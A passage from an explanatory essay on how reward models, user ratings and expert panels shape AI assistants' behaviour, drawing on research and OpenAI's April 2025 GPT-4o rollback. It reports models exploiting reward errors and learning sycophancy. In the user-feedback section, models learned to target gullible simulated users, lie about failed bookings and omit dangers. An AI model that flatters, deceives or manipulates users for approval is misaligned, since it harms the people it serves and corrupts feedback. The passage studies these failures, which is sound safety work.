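If reward models make different mistakes, averaging several of them should cancel some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used combinations of five reward models to select the best of several sampled summaries. A larger reward model then compared the selected summary with one from the starting model. It scored the selected summary higher 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for five that shared a pretraining run, and 90% for five with separate pretraining runs.

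An ensemble doesn't help with mistakes that all its members share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy on the assistant conversations, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons, so the labellers had shown no clear preference for them. On the summaries, training against an ensemble doubled the length of the output. A similar shared error could favour the sleep tips over answer A.

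Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for examples near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for examples far from the training data. The members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction there, so their agreement looks like confidence.

A second reward model used as a check can have the same weakness as the first. Eisenstein and colleagues found more over-optimisation when they judged policies with PaLM 2, a general language model, than when they used a reward model trained on the same comparisons as the first.

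Separate pretraining runs are also expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper methods from later work, including putting several scoring layers on one shared network and averaging the parameters of reward models trained under different conditions. These methods share more of the network, so they seem unlikely to remove errors that come from shared pretraining.

### Low average error and a bad policy

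In the example with the hopeless reply, the reward model is wrong about only one in 1,000 of the starting model's answers, by 4.5 points, so its average error on those answers is 0.0045 points. But a policy that optimises the score hard enough ends up giving the hopeless reply nearly every time, and loses 3.5 points of true value compared with always giving answer A. Fluri and colleagues call this an error-regret mismatch, where regret is the value lost by not following the best policy.

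Keeping the average error below a fixed threshold doesn't prevent this. If the hopeless reply were one answer in a million, the average error would fall to 0.0000045 points, but with a weak enough penalty the loss would still be 3.5.

This is a worst case that actual training may never reach. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy gradient methods, which are normally used in RLHF and learn from answers that the policy samples. It proves that errors on answers with a very low starting probability have a negligible effect on the outcome. Nemotron-Cascade sampled eight answers per prompt. An answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 1% of such groups of eight, and a one-in-a-million answer hardly ever appears.

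According to the same analysis, some errors help. A policy can get stuck for a long time on mediocre answers that earn mediocre scores, so a reward model that scored the sleep tips too low would push the policy away from them sooner. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which their reward model had not been trained on unfinished reasoning and typically gave it low scores, and this discouraged overlong answers.

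These results make the one-in-a-million case less worrying. They are less reassuring about errors such as the bonus for lists, because the starting model already writes lists often enough for training to reinforce them. A developer who knows only the average error can't tell which kind of error the reward model makes.

### The coverage coefficient

Theorists describe the gap between the data and the policy with a coverage coefficient. It is the largest ratio between the probability that the target policy gives an answer and the probability that the data-collecting policy gave it:

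$$C = \max_{y} \frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}$$

The target policy is the one the developer hopes to reach. $C$ is 1 if the target policy and the data-collecting policy are identical, and infinite if the target policy gives an answer that the data-collecting policy never gives.

Take just two answers to the late-night message. The model that wrote the answers for comparison gave answer A 2% of the time and the sleep tips 98% of the time, while the target gives A 90% of the time:

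| | Data-collecting policy | Target policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2% | 90% | 45 |
| Sleep tips | 98% | 10% | 0.10 |

The coefficient is 45. The data contain many sleep tips, which the target rarely needs, and very few examples of A. If the developer samples two answers at a time for labellers to compare, only 39 pairs in 1,000 contain both a sleep tip and an example of A.

In *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025), the data required grows in proportion to this coefficient, $C$. With $S$ situations and a tolerated loss of $\varepsilon$, a good method needs on the order of $S\,C/\varepsilon^2$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for how far ahead the policy must plan. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better in the worst case. The theorems assume a finite list of situations and known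 rewards. Knowing the rewards makes the problem easier in one respect than learning from comparisons.

The same kind of ratio explains the error-regret mismatch. If $C_\pi$ is the coefficient for the policy that training actually produces, its average error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|\hat r - r| \;\le\; C_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\,|\hat r - r|$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $r$ the true value. A policy that always gives the hopeless reply has a ratio of 1 to 0.001, or 1,000, which turns the average error of 0.0045 into 4.5.

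Covering the target policy's answers isn't enough if training can lead the model to give other answers. Chi and colleagues describe a remedy called pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of poorly covered choices, so the data only need to cover what the target policy does. Eisenstein and colleagues tried a rough version of this by subtracting the disagreement among an ensemble's members from their average score. This method fails when the members share a mistake.

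### Fresh answers from the current model

Another remedy is on-policy data collection. The developer repeatedly samples answers from the current policy, has someone compare them, and trains on the results. Ordinary RLHF also samples new answers, but only the reward model scores them.

Suppose one round of training raises the probability of answer A from 2% to 30%. The coverage coefficient falls from 45 to 3, and 420 pairs in 1,000 now contain both answers. On-policy collection can also expose the hopeless reply, which appears in about 2 pairs in 1,000 from the starting model but in roughly 60 once it makes up 3% of answers. Labellers can then mark it down before it dominates the model's answers.

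Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that this can save a great deal of data. They study DPO with a measure of coverage based on how much the features of answers vary, which never exceeds the largest probability ratio. If $C$ is the worst value of this measure for any policy within distance $R$ of the target, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error, then leaving out constants and most logarithms:

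- learning only from the starting model's answers takes at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons
- learning on-policy takes about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, whichever is larger.

With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the numbers of comparisons are 100,000 and about 4,900, respectively. The omitted constants can be large, so only the contrast between these numbers is very informative. In experiments, Kim and colleagues also found that on-policy DPO outperformed DPO with fixed data and improved steadily from round to round.

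The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and that all prompts come from one fixed distribution. It also assumes that the target belongs to a simple class of policies, in which fixed features of an answer determine how far its probability moves. The target's answers must vary enough for the data to reveal the effect of every feature, and coverage must change fairly smoothly with distance from the target.

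Kim and colleagues note that if the labels are systematically wrong, the policy converges on the labeller's preferences instead. Fresh answers therefore don't fix the misleading feedback described in the previous section. Even the on-policy method also needs a first batch of roughly $C$ comparisons. If the starting model gives answer A once in a million samples, the first rounds may never produce it.

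The assumption about prompts matters most for rare situations. Chi and colleagues define their coefficient over pairs of a situation and an action, so for an assistant it splits into two factors:

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{use}}(x)}{\rho_{\text{train}}(x)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first factor is how often a prompt occurs in use divided by how often it occurs in training. Suppose messages like the late-night one make up 0.05% of use but 0.001% of the training prompts. The first factor is then 50, so the ratio for answer A starts at $50 \times 45 = 2{,}250$. The on-policy round lowers it to 150. Even if the policy already matched the target, the ratio would still be 50. If the training prompts include no such message, the ratio is infinite however many fresh answers the developer collects.

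An infinite ratio doesn't prove that the assistant will answer badly, because the ratio doesn't account for similarities between prompts. A reward model that has learned from similar messages may still score answers to the late-night message accurately, but the developer would need some of the missing prompts to check.

Kim and colleagues also propose a sampling scheme that chooses prompts as well as answers and removes the dependence on coverage within two rounds. The scheme has to go through every prompt in a known set before training starts, so it can't add a prompt that nobody thought to include.

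## What user ratings reward and whom they miss

Users send an assistant prompts that no developer thought to include, and some also rate its answers. These ratings cover far more situations than paid labelling does. But they record whether a user liked an answer when they read it, and most answers get no rating.

### How ratings enter training

Users can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two answers shown side by side. They also give feedback unintentionally when they keep using the assistant or leave. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so the Bradley-Terry formula, which models comparisons, doesn't apply to it directly. Developers can train a reward model to predict the rating, or use a method such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains the policy on single answers marked good or bad.

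Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would give an answer a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Only about 0.1% of answers get one, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. They then added the predicted reaction to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting models on real users:

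| Weight on Love Reactions | Change in Love Reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave hearts to cheerful farewells, so the models learned to say goodbye. The model with the highest weight sometimes did so in every turn. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user says they are unhappy, and the reward model scores an answer that ends with a list of support resources higher than one that ends by asking what is on their mind. For the late-night message, such a reward might favour giving a crisis line but discourage asking about suicide.

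The reward model also penalised some correct refusals, because people rarely react warmly to being refused. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to offset the penalty.

Developers often use usage measures to choose which model to keep. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's character chatbots, built between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta typically gave the new and old versions 10% of traffic each for a week, then compared how many people engaged and how much. It switched reinforcement learning methods because the new one produced more engagement. Repeated choices like this can shape a model much as a reward does, even if usage never appears in the training objective.

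### Who responds, and when

The live test by Han and colleagues used at least a million prompts for each model. If 0.05% of prompts resembled the late-night message, a million would include about 500 such messages, which would produce half a Love Reaction at the average rate. With a billion prompts, such messages would produce about 500 Love Reactions, so a very large service can collect reactions even to rare situations.

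But people who rate an answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people receive answer A, in which the assistant asks about suicide and gives a crisis line, and 70% of them find it helpful. Many of those 700 have left to make a phone call, so only 1% of them rate the answer, compared with 4% of the other 300. The developer sees 7 thumbs-up and 12 thumbs-down, or 37% approval. If half the readers of the sleep tips are satisfied, and 3% of both satisfied and dissatisfied readers respond, the tips get 50% approval and look better than answer A. Collecting ten times as many ratings would not change either percentage.

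Even if every user responded, they could approve of answers that don't benefit them. Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. In their experiments with 2,405 participants, published in *Science* in 2026, a single sycophantic exchange made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. In the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the sycophantic answers as higher quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who looked only at ratings and return visits would have picked the sycophantic model.

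Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models and found rare cases in which the conversation undermined the user's ability to make decisions. The affected users initially rated these conversations positively, according to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far a model would go to win approval. Their experiment is now fairly old. It mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Language models also played the users: GPT-4o-mini rated the answers in the harmful-advice setting, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself did so in the other three. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, received positive or negative ratings and trained on them with KTO. The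 conversations started from about 128,000 generated openings in four settings:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | No mention of an error, which the user couldn't see | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
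| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although at first the model had given almost entirely harmless answers in three of the four settings.

In these first runs, every user rewarded bad answers. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the therapy setting, so they divided its users into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, and the others did not. The opening text also gave each user traits suggesting that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and still answered the rest appropriately. Williams and colleagues report that the result doesn't depend on the exact cue and holds even when the model isn't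 told that these users are gullible.

Two percent is 40 times the share used for the late-night message, but it is still small. The group had a strong effect because the model could distinguish its members from other users, so it could change its answers to them without losing approval from anyone else. Paid labelling offers less opportunity for this because a model normally has no information about the labeller who will judge its answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that labellers share.

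The researchers tried two kinds of remedy. The first, mixing ordinary safety data into every round, had little effect in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale, as well as training against the rejected answers. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the bad material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that passed.

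Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the starting model. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not make the therapy answers much safer. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers have to inspect the model's answers to the kinds of users seen in training.

Similar behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments still involved no real users, and the researchers call the feedback in the harmful-advice setting unrealistic. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real people would rate answers this way. The findings about sycophantic advice make that plausible, though rewarding an answer that takes the user's side in an argument is very different from rewarding one that encourages violence or theft.

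### A later test with hidden goals

Real assistants often can't tell what a user wants. To study this, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on conversations, again with simulated users, and used the users' emotional reactions as the reward. They varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half of them by people whom the forum's readers had judged to be at fault.

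When the goal was hidden, the model sided more often with both at-fault posters and those not at fault, though it could still tell the two groups apart as well as before. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, it sided with at-fault posters 3–4 points more often. With no validation-seekers, it sided with them at close to the original model's rate of 34%.

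A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let $s$ be the share of users who want validation, $a$ the reward gained by siding with them, and $b$ the reward lost by siding with anyone else, which is larger when the poster is more clearly at fault. A model that can't tell the users apart gains by siding with a poster whenever

$$s\,a > (1-s)\,b$$

If $a$ is 1 and a quarter of users want validation, the model sides with posters for whom $b$ is below 0.33. If half of users want validation, the limit rises to 1. The model still distinguishes clear fault from slight fault, but it sides with more posters who are at fault.

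Asking for honesty barely helped. The rate rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who didn't ask.

When the training conversations stated the user's goal, the result resembled that of Williams and colleagues. The model sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and sided with other at-fault posters less often than the original model did. This supports the earlier finding and shows that it depends on what the model can learn about the user. An assistant that remembers past conversations might therefore flatter some users heavily instead of flattering everyone a little.

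The controlled experiments by Zhang and colleagues involved no real users either, and one model served as both the simulator and one of the two main judges. Zhang and colleagues also checked published models trained for empathy. Five of the six usable ones sided more often than their base models with at-fault posters who asked for honesty, although those models differ from their bases in other ways too.

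### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In a brief first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that the update had put too much weight on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

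OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including to the handling of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An extra signal can do this by reducing the share of the total weight given to existing signals. With Han and colleagues' weights, for example, adding Love Reactions at 0.3 to helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 reduces helpfulness from 70% of the total weight to 54%.

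OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no separate results for each change, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In a trial with a small number of users, ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns also suggested that people liked the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the launch process tracked it. The safety tests covered questions about suicide and health, but the ones that could block a launch focused mostly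 on malicious users.

OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's impressions. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial measured whether people liked the model but had no signal for whether they liked being flattered.

By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then committed to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and letting behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, and planned an optional early trial for some updates. Neither account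 includes results showing how well these measures worked.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Measurements of sycophancy depend heavily on how researchers define it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as endorsing a false belief that the user has revealed, which excludes mistakes the model would make anyway. Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues also count unearned approval of a person's actions or self-image. On that broader measure, 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models approved of the poster's actions in 51% of Reddit cases where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

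Sycophancy rates seem to be lower in ordinary conversations. To study how people ask Claude for personal guidance, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged and gave only deserved praise. Willison (2026), a programmer, quotes the results on his blog. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those on relationships and 38% of those on spirituality. These figures can't be compared directly with the 51%, which comes from cases chosen because the user was in the wrong. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationships and improved in other areas too.

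The broader trend is less clear. Gubailovsky's *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More*, a Russian news report, describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. In that study, nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, while sycophancy grew.

Training after pretraining appears to contribute to some forms of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every checkpoint with later training. That later training includes supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that human ratings are the cause.

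Small choices in a test can change the result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that wording a user's claim as a question instead of an assertion changes the measured rate substantially, and that researchers often rely on automated judges that nobody has checked against human perception. Zhang and colleagues found that one existing measure of validation didn't rise in their trained models, because it also counted warm answers that told the poster what they had done wrong.

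### Failures that only users find

User feedback reveals failures that specialists never thought to test for. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy but recognised the problem within days while monitoring early use, including user feedback. It also learned that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more often than they had a year earlier. Paid labellers or an expert panel working from a fixed set of prompts would not have discovered that.

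This works best when users can see that something is wrong and dislike it. A programmer whose code won't run can report it immediately, and so can someone whose harmless question the model refuses. The simulated traveller who believed a ticket was booked had nothing to report yet. People who enjoy an assistant's agreement may never complain, and a person who gets sleep tips in reply to the late-night message may not realise the answer missed anything.

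How the developer handles complaints also matters. A few hundred thumbs-down ratings hardly change an average over millions, but someone who reads those conversations may find a failure that no test covers. They still have to judge whether the user was right, since people also mark down correct refusals.

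## What expert panels contribute to a model

A crisis counsellor who read the late-night message would probably notice a risk that a contractor or the user might miss. But there are too few counsellors to read every conversation, so a developer needs a way to apply their judgement to the ones they don't read. An expert panel is a small group of specialists who write guidance or example answers, or rate the model's answers.

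### Routes into a model

A specialist's judgement can reach a model by at least six routes, which differ a lot in how many conversations they affect:

| What the specialist does | What this produces | How it enters training or testing | Cases it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defines a category of risk | A written definition, often with good and bad answers | Staff use it to select prompts, filter examples and instruct graders | Every conversation that someone or something recognises as fitting |
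| Writes an ideal answer | One answer to one prompt | The model imitates it, or a grader uses it as a reference | That prompt, and similar ones if the model generalises |
| Rates answers | Scores or comparisons | They train a reward model or measure a finished assistant | The rated answers, and others through the reward model |
| Writes a rubric | Criteria for one prompt or type of prompt | An automated grader (a model that applies the criteria) scores answers | Any number of answers to those prompts |
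| Probes the model before release | A report of failures | Staff fix them or add a test | The failures the specialist thought to look for |
| Advises on policy | A recommendation | Staff change a rule or product | Potentially every conversation, if the developer agrees |

A definition can affect more conversations than anything else on this list, but everything built on it inherits its gaps. For instance, a panel that rated only conversations fitting Markov and colleagues' definition of self-harm would never see the late-night message.

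Ideal answers written by experts cover far fewer cases, and they may be no better than what the model already writes. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians answered representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate physician panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher and found that they missed fewer warning signs. Search Engine Journal notes that OpenAI hasn't published the results for outside review. If the results hold up, specialists may contribute more by judging answers than by writing them, at least on ordinary health questions.

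### OpenAI's mental-health work

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to improve its answers in three areas: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) credits more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners with supporting the work. They belong to OpenAI's Global Physician Network, which had nearly 300 members. The process had five steps:

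| Step | OpenAI's staff and models | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | Mapped types of potential harm | Endorsed the areas of focus |
| Begin to measure it | Built tests, and studied real conversations and users | Helped produce some of the tests |
| Validate the approach | Supplied definitions and policies | Reviewed them, along with other safety experts |
| Reduce the risks | Trained the model further and changed the product | Wrote ideal answers and gave guidance |
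| Keep measuring | Ran automated tests and estimated failure rates in live use | Reviewed over 1,800 answers |

Much of this depends on what OpenAI calls taxonomies, detailed written guides to the features of sensitive conversations and to good and bad answers. OpenAI uses them to teach the model and to track its performance. OpenAI says that it builds the guides and that outside experts review its definitions. It also revised the Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave, to say explicitly that models should pay closer attention to indirect signals of suicide risk, which would cover the late-night message. Eating disorders, however, don't appear in any of the three areas as OpenAI describes them, and a clinician reviewing a definition of psychosis may not think to raise them.

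The 170 clinicians each did one or more of four jobs: writing ideal answers, analysing the model's answers, rating the safety of answers from different models, or giving general guidance. OpenAI doesn't say how many people did each job, so the total could include some who only gave general guidance.

The best-documented contribution is the review of 1,800 answers by psychiatrists and psychologists. The review seems to consist of three comparisons with the older GPT-4o, with sample sizes of 677, 630 and 507, which add up to 1,814. If all 170 clinicians took part, they would have reviewed only about 11 answers each. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports 900 million weekly users, so that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

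Models therefore did most of the scoring. OpenAI ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) confirms that language models grade tests of this kind. OpenAI's headline figure, a 65–80% reduction in unsatisfactory answers, comes from its own estimates of live use, not from the clinicians' ratings.

It is hard to tell how much the clinicians changed the model. The October post doesn't include the taxonomies, the number of ideal answers or details of how OpenAI used them in training. OpenAI also doesn't say who chose the 1,800 answers, whether reviewers knew which model had written each one, or how it handled the roughly one-quarter of cases in which they disagreed.

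### From a few judgements to many

Rubrics let a panel's judgement apply to answers that nobody has written yet. The best-known example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own list of criteria. OpenAI built it with more than 250 physicians, according to Digital Health Insights' *OpenAI creates HealthBench, a tool to evaluate healthcare AI chat models* (2025). *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at 48,000 criteria, while HealthDay's *OpenAI releases HealthBench dataset to test AI in health care* (2025) gives more than 57,000, perhaps because some criteria apply to several conversations. Both figures work out to around ten per conversation. Once physicians have written the criteria, a language model can apply them to the answers of any assistant, including ones built years later.

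The same scores can serve as a reward. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, give each prompt $x$ a rubric of $k$ criteria and score an answer $y$ as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the grader decides that the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. They used weights of 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are mistakes an answer should avoid. With those weights, a rubric for the late-night message might look like this:

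| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Sleep tips | Hopeless reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about suicide | 1.0 | Yes | No | No |
| Acknowledges the distress | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives a crisis line | 0.7 | Yes | No | No |
| Offers help with sleep | 0.3 | No | Yes | No |
| Avoids agreeing that things are hopeless | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| **Score without the last criterion** | | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

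During training, the policy samples 16 answers to each prompt, the grader scores them all, and training favours those that score above the group's average. One of the training sets has about 20,000 medical prompts with an average of 7.5 criteria each, so checking every criterion separately for each of the 16 answers takes about 2.4 million yes-or-no judgements per pass through the data. By June 2026, the physicians in OpenAI's network had reviewed just over 700,000 answers.

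Physicians didn't write the rubrics for those 20,000 prompts. GPT-4o did, working from reference answers in existing datasets. To find out how much this matters, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians' rubrics exist, and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Source of training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rubrics that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
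| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Grader's overall score, with a reference answer but no rubric | 31.7% |
| Grader's overall score, with neither | 23.9% |
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |

A model given a good reference answer could write rubrics that were about as useful for training as those written by physicians. Imitating expert answers did worst, so in this test the answers were more useful as a source of criteria than as examples to copy. The evidence is weaker because GPT-4o-mini graded answers in both training and the main evaluation, so any mistake it makes consistently would raise both the reward and the final score.

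Some researchers do without a panel. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a system called QuRL that draws its criteria for each question from web resources. By contrast, OpenAI's physicians write health scenarios and rubrics and help to train the company's health features, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. But OpenAI's June 2026 post describes the rubrics only as a way to measure answers, so it isn't clear whether they also serve as a reward.

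### What gets lost on the way

A grader that follows a rubric perfectly still misses whatever the rubric omits. Without the last criterion in the example, the hopeless reply would score higher than the sleep tips, because it acknowledges the person's distress and no other criterion penalizes it. Even the full rubric misses some dangers. An answer that does everything A does, then adds that there is no need to tell anyone else, would still score 0.92 because no criterion mentions secrecy.

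Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, which worked better in their tests than adding up scores for each criterion. A grader with that much freedom might penalise the added sentence, but because the rubric doesn't cover it, the grader would be relying on its own judgement, which nobody on the panel has checked.

Specialists are probably hardest to replace in writing pitfalls. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls that a model had written, the trained policy's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that good pitfalls are difficult to write because doing so requires anticipating how the model will fail, which often takes human intuition and expertise. The pitfalls may also have helped in a few serious cases, but averaging over 1,000 prompts hid the effect.

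A panel can't replace rubrics for individual prompts with one general list. Gunjal and colleagues tested a fixed set of criteria, such as whether an answer is concise and correct, and it did worse than prompt-specific rubrics because it missed what each prompt required. A rare situation therefore needs its own rubric, and someone has to include a prompt about it before the panel can write one.

Some of what a counsellor knows may not fit into a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues want each criterion to be something a grader can check in isolation, without specialist knowledge. A grader can easily check whether an answer gives a crisis line, but it is much harder to check in this way whether the answer offers it so abruptly that the person feels dismissed. A rubric may therefore reward the phone number without accounting for how the person is likely to receive it.

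The grader adds its own errors. If it judges each of the five criteria correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. Systematic errors are worse. If the grader accepted "I hope you're staying safe" as a direct question about suicide, training would favour that phrase, just as it favours responses that a reward model mistakenly scores highly.

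One way to check a grader is to have it and physicians apply the same criteria to the same answers and count how often they agree. Gunjal and colleagues instead used roughly 3,000 HealthBench prompts, each with an answer that practitioners had approved. They edited each answer to make a worse version and had graders of several sizes score both. Graders of every size scored the approved answer higher more often with a rubric than without one, and the smallest improved the most. This supports using rubrics, but the task is easier than ranking two plausible answers that a policy has written. Even a grader that agreed with physicians on every criterion would miss whatever the physicians left out of the criteria.

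A grader may also check for something narrower than the panel intended. In the addendum, OpenAI describes its mental-health and emotional-reliance tests as checks that the model produced no disallowed content. The October post reports what appear to be the same scores, apart from rounding, as rates of compliance with desired behaviour. A response can avoid disallowed content without showing the desired behaviour. For example, seven sensible sleep tips contain nothing that a policy would obviously disallow, but a clinician who wanted the assistant to ask about suicide would mark them down.

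### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic relies more on its own staff. *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025) explains that the company uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for appropriate answers. It defines "appropriate" using both human preference data and data generated from Anthropic's own thinking about Claude's character. In-house experts advise on what Claude should and shouldn't do in sensitive conversations.

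Outside specialists contribute at other stages. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries, supplies the helplines that Claude's website displays when a classifier detects possible risk. Anthropic also consulted it on empathetic crisis response. The International Association for Suicide Prevention began convening clinicians, researchers and people with personal experience of suicidal thoughts to advise on Claude's training, product design and testing. Anthropic doesn't say how many specialists are involved and reports no outside ratings of Claude's answers. Its tests do include indirect expressions of distress, the category that includes the late-night message.

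Google discloses less about its process. In *An update on our mental health work*, Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) write that Google developed a redesigned help panel for its Gemini assistant "with clinical experts", and that clinical, engineering and safety teams work on its responses. Jones Bell is a clinical director at the company. They don't say how many experts took part, who they were or whether any rated answers.

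Both companies use specialists partly to improve what appears around the model's answer, such as a helpline banner. The banner works even when the model's reply is poor, which is an advantage over training. But it appears only if a classifier detects the risk, and the classifier might miss it in the late-night message.

Developers also seek advice together. Partnership on AI, which develops guidance for AI companies, held a two-day workshop at OpenAI's office, described in its *When a chatbot becomes your therapist*. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI met the American Psychological Association, other mental-health bodies and people who had experienced self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Partnership on AI (2026) argues for shared guidance because chatbots detect and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways. A common standard would reach far more users than one company's panel, but any omission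 would affect every company that adopted it.

### Who sits on the panel

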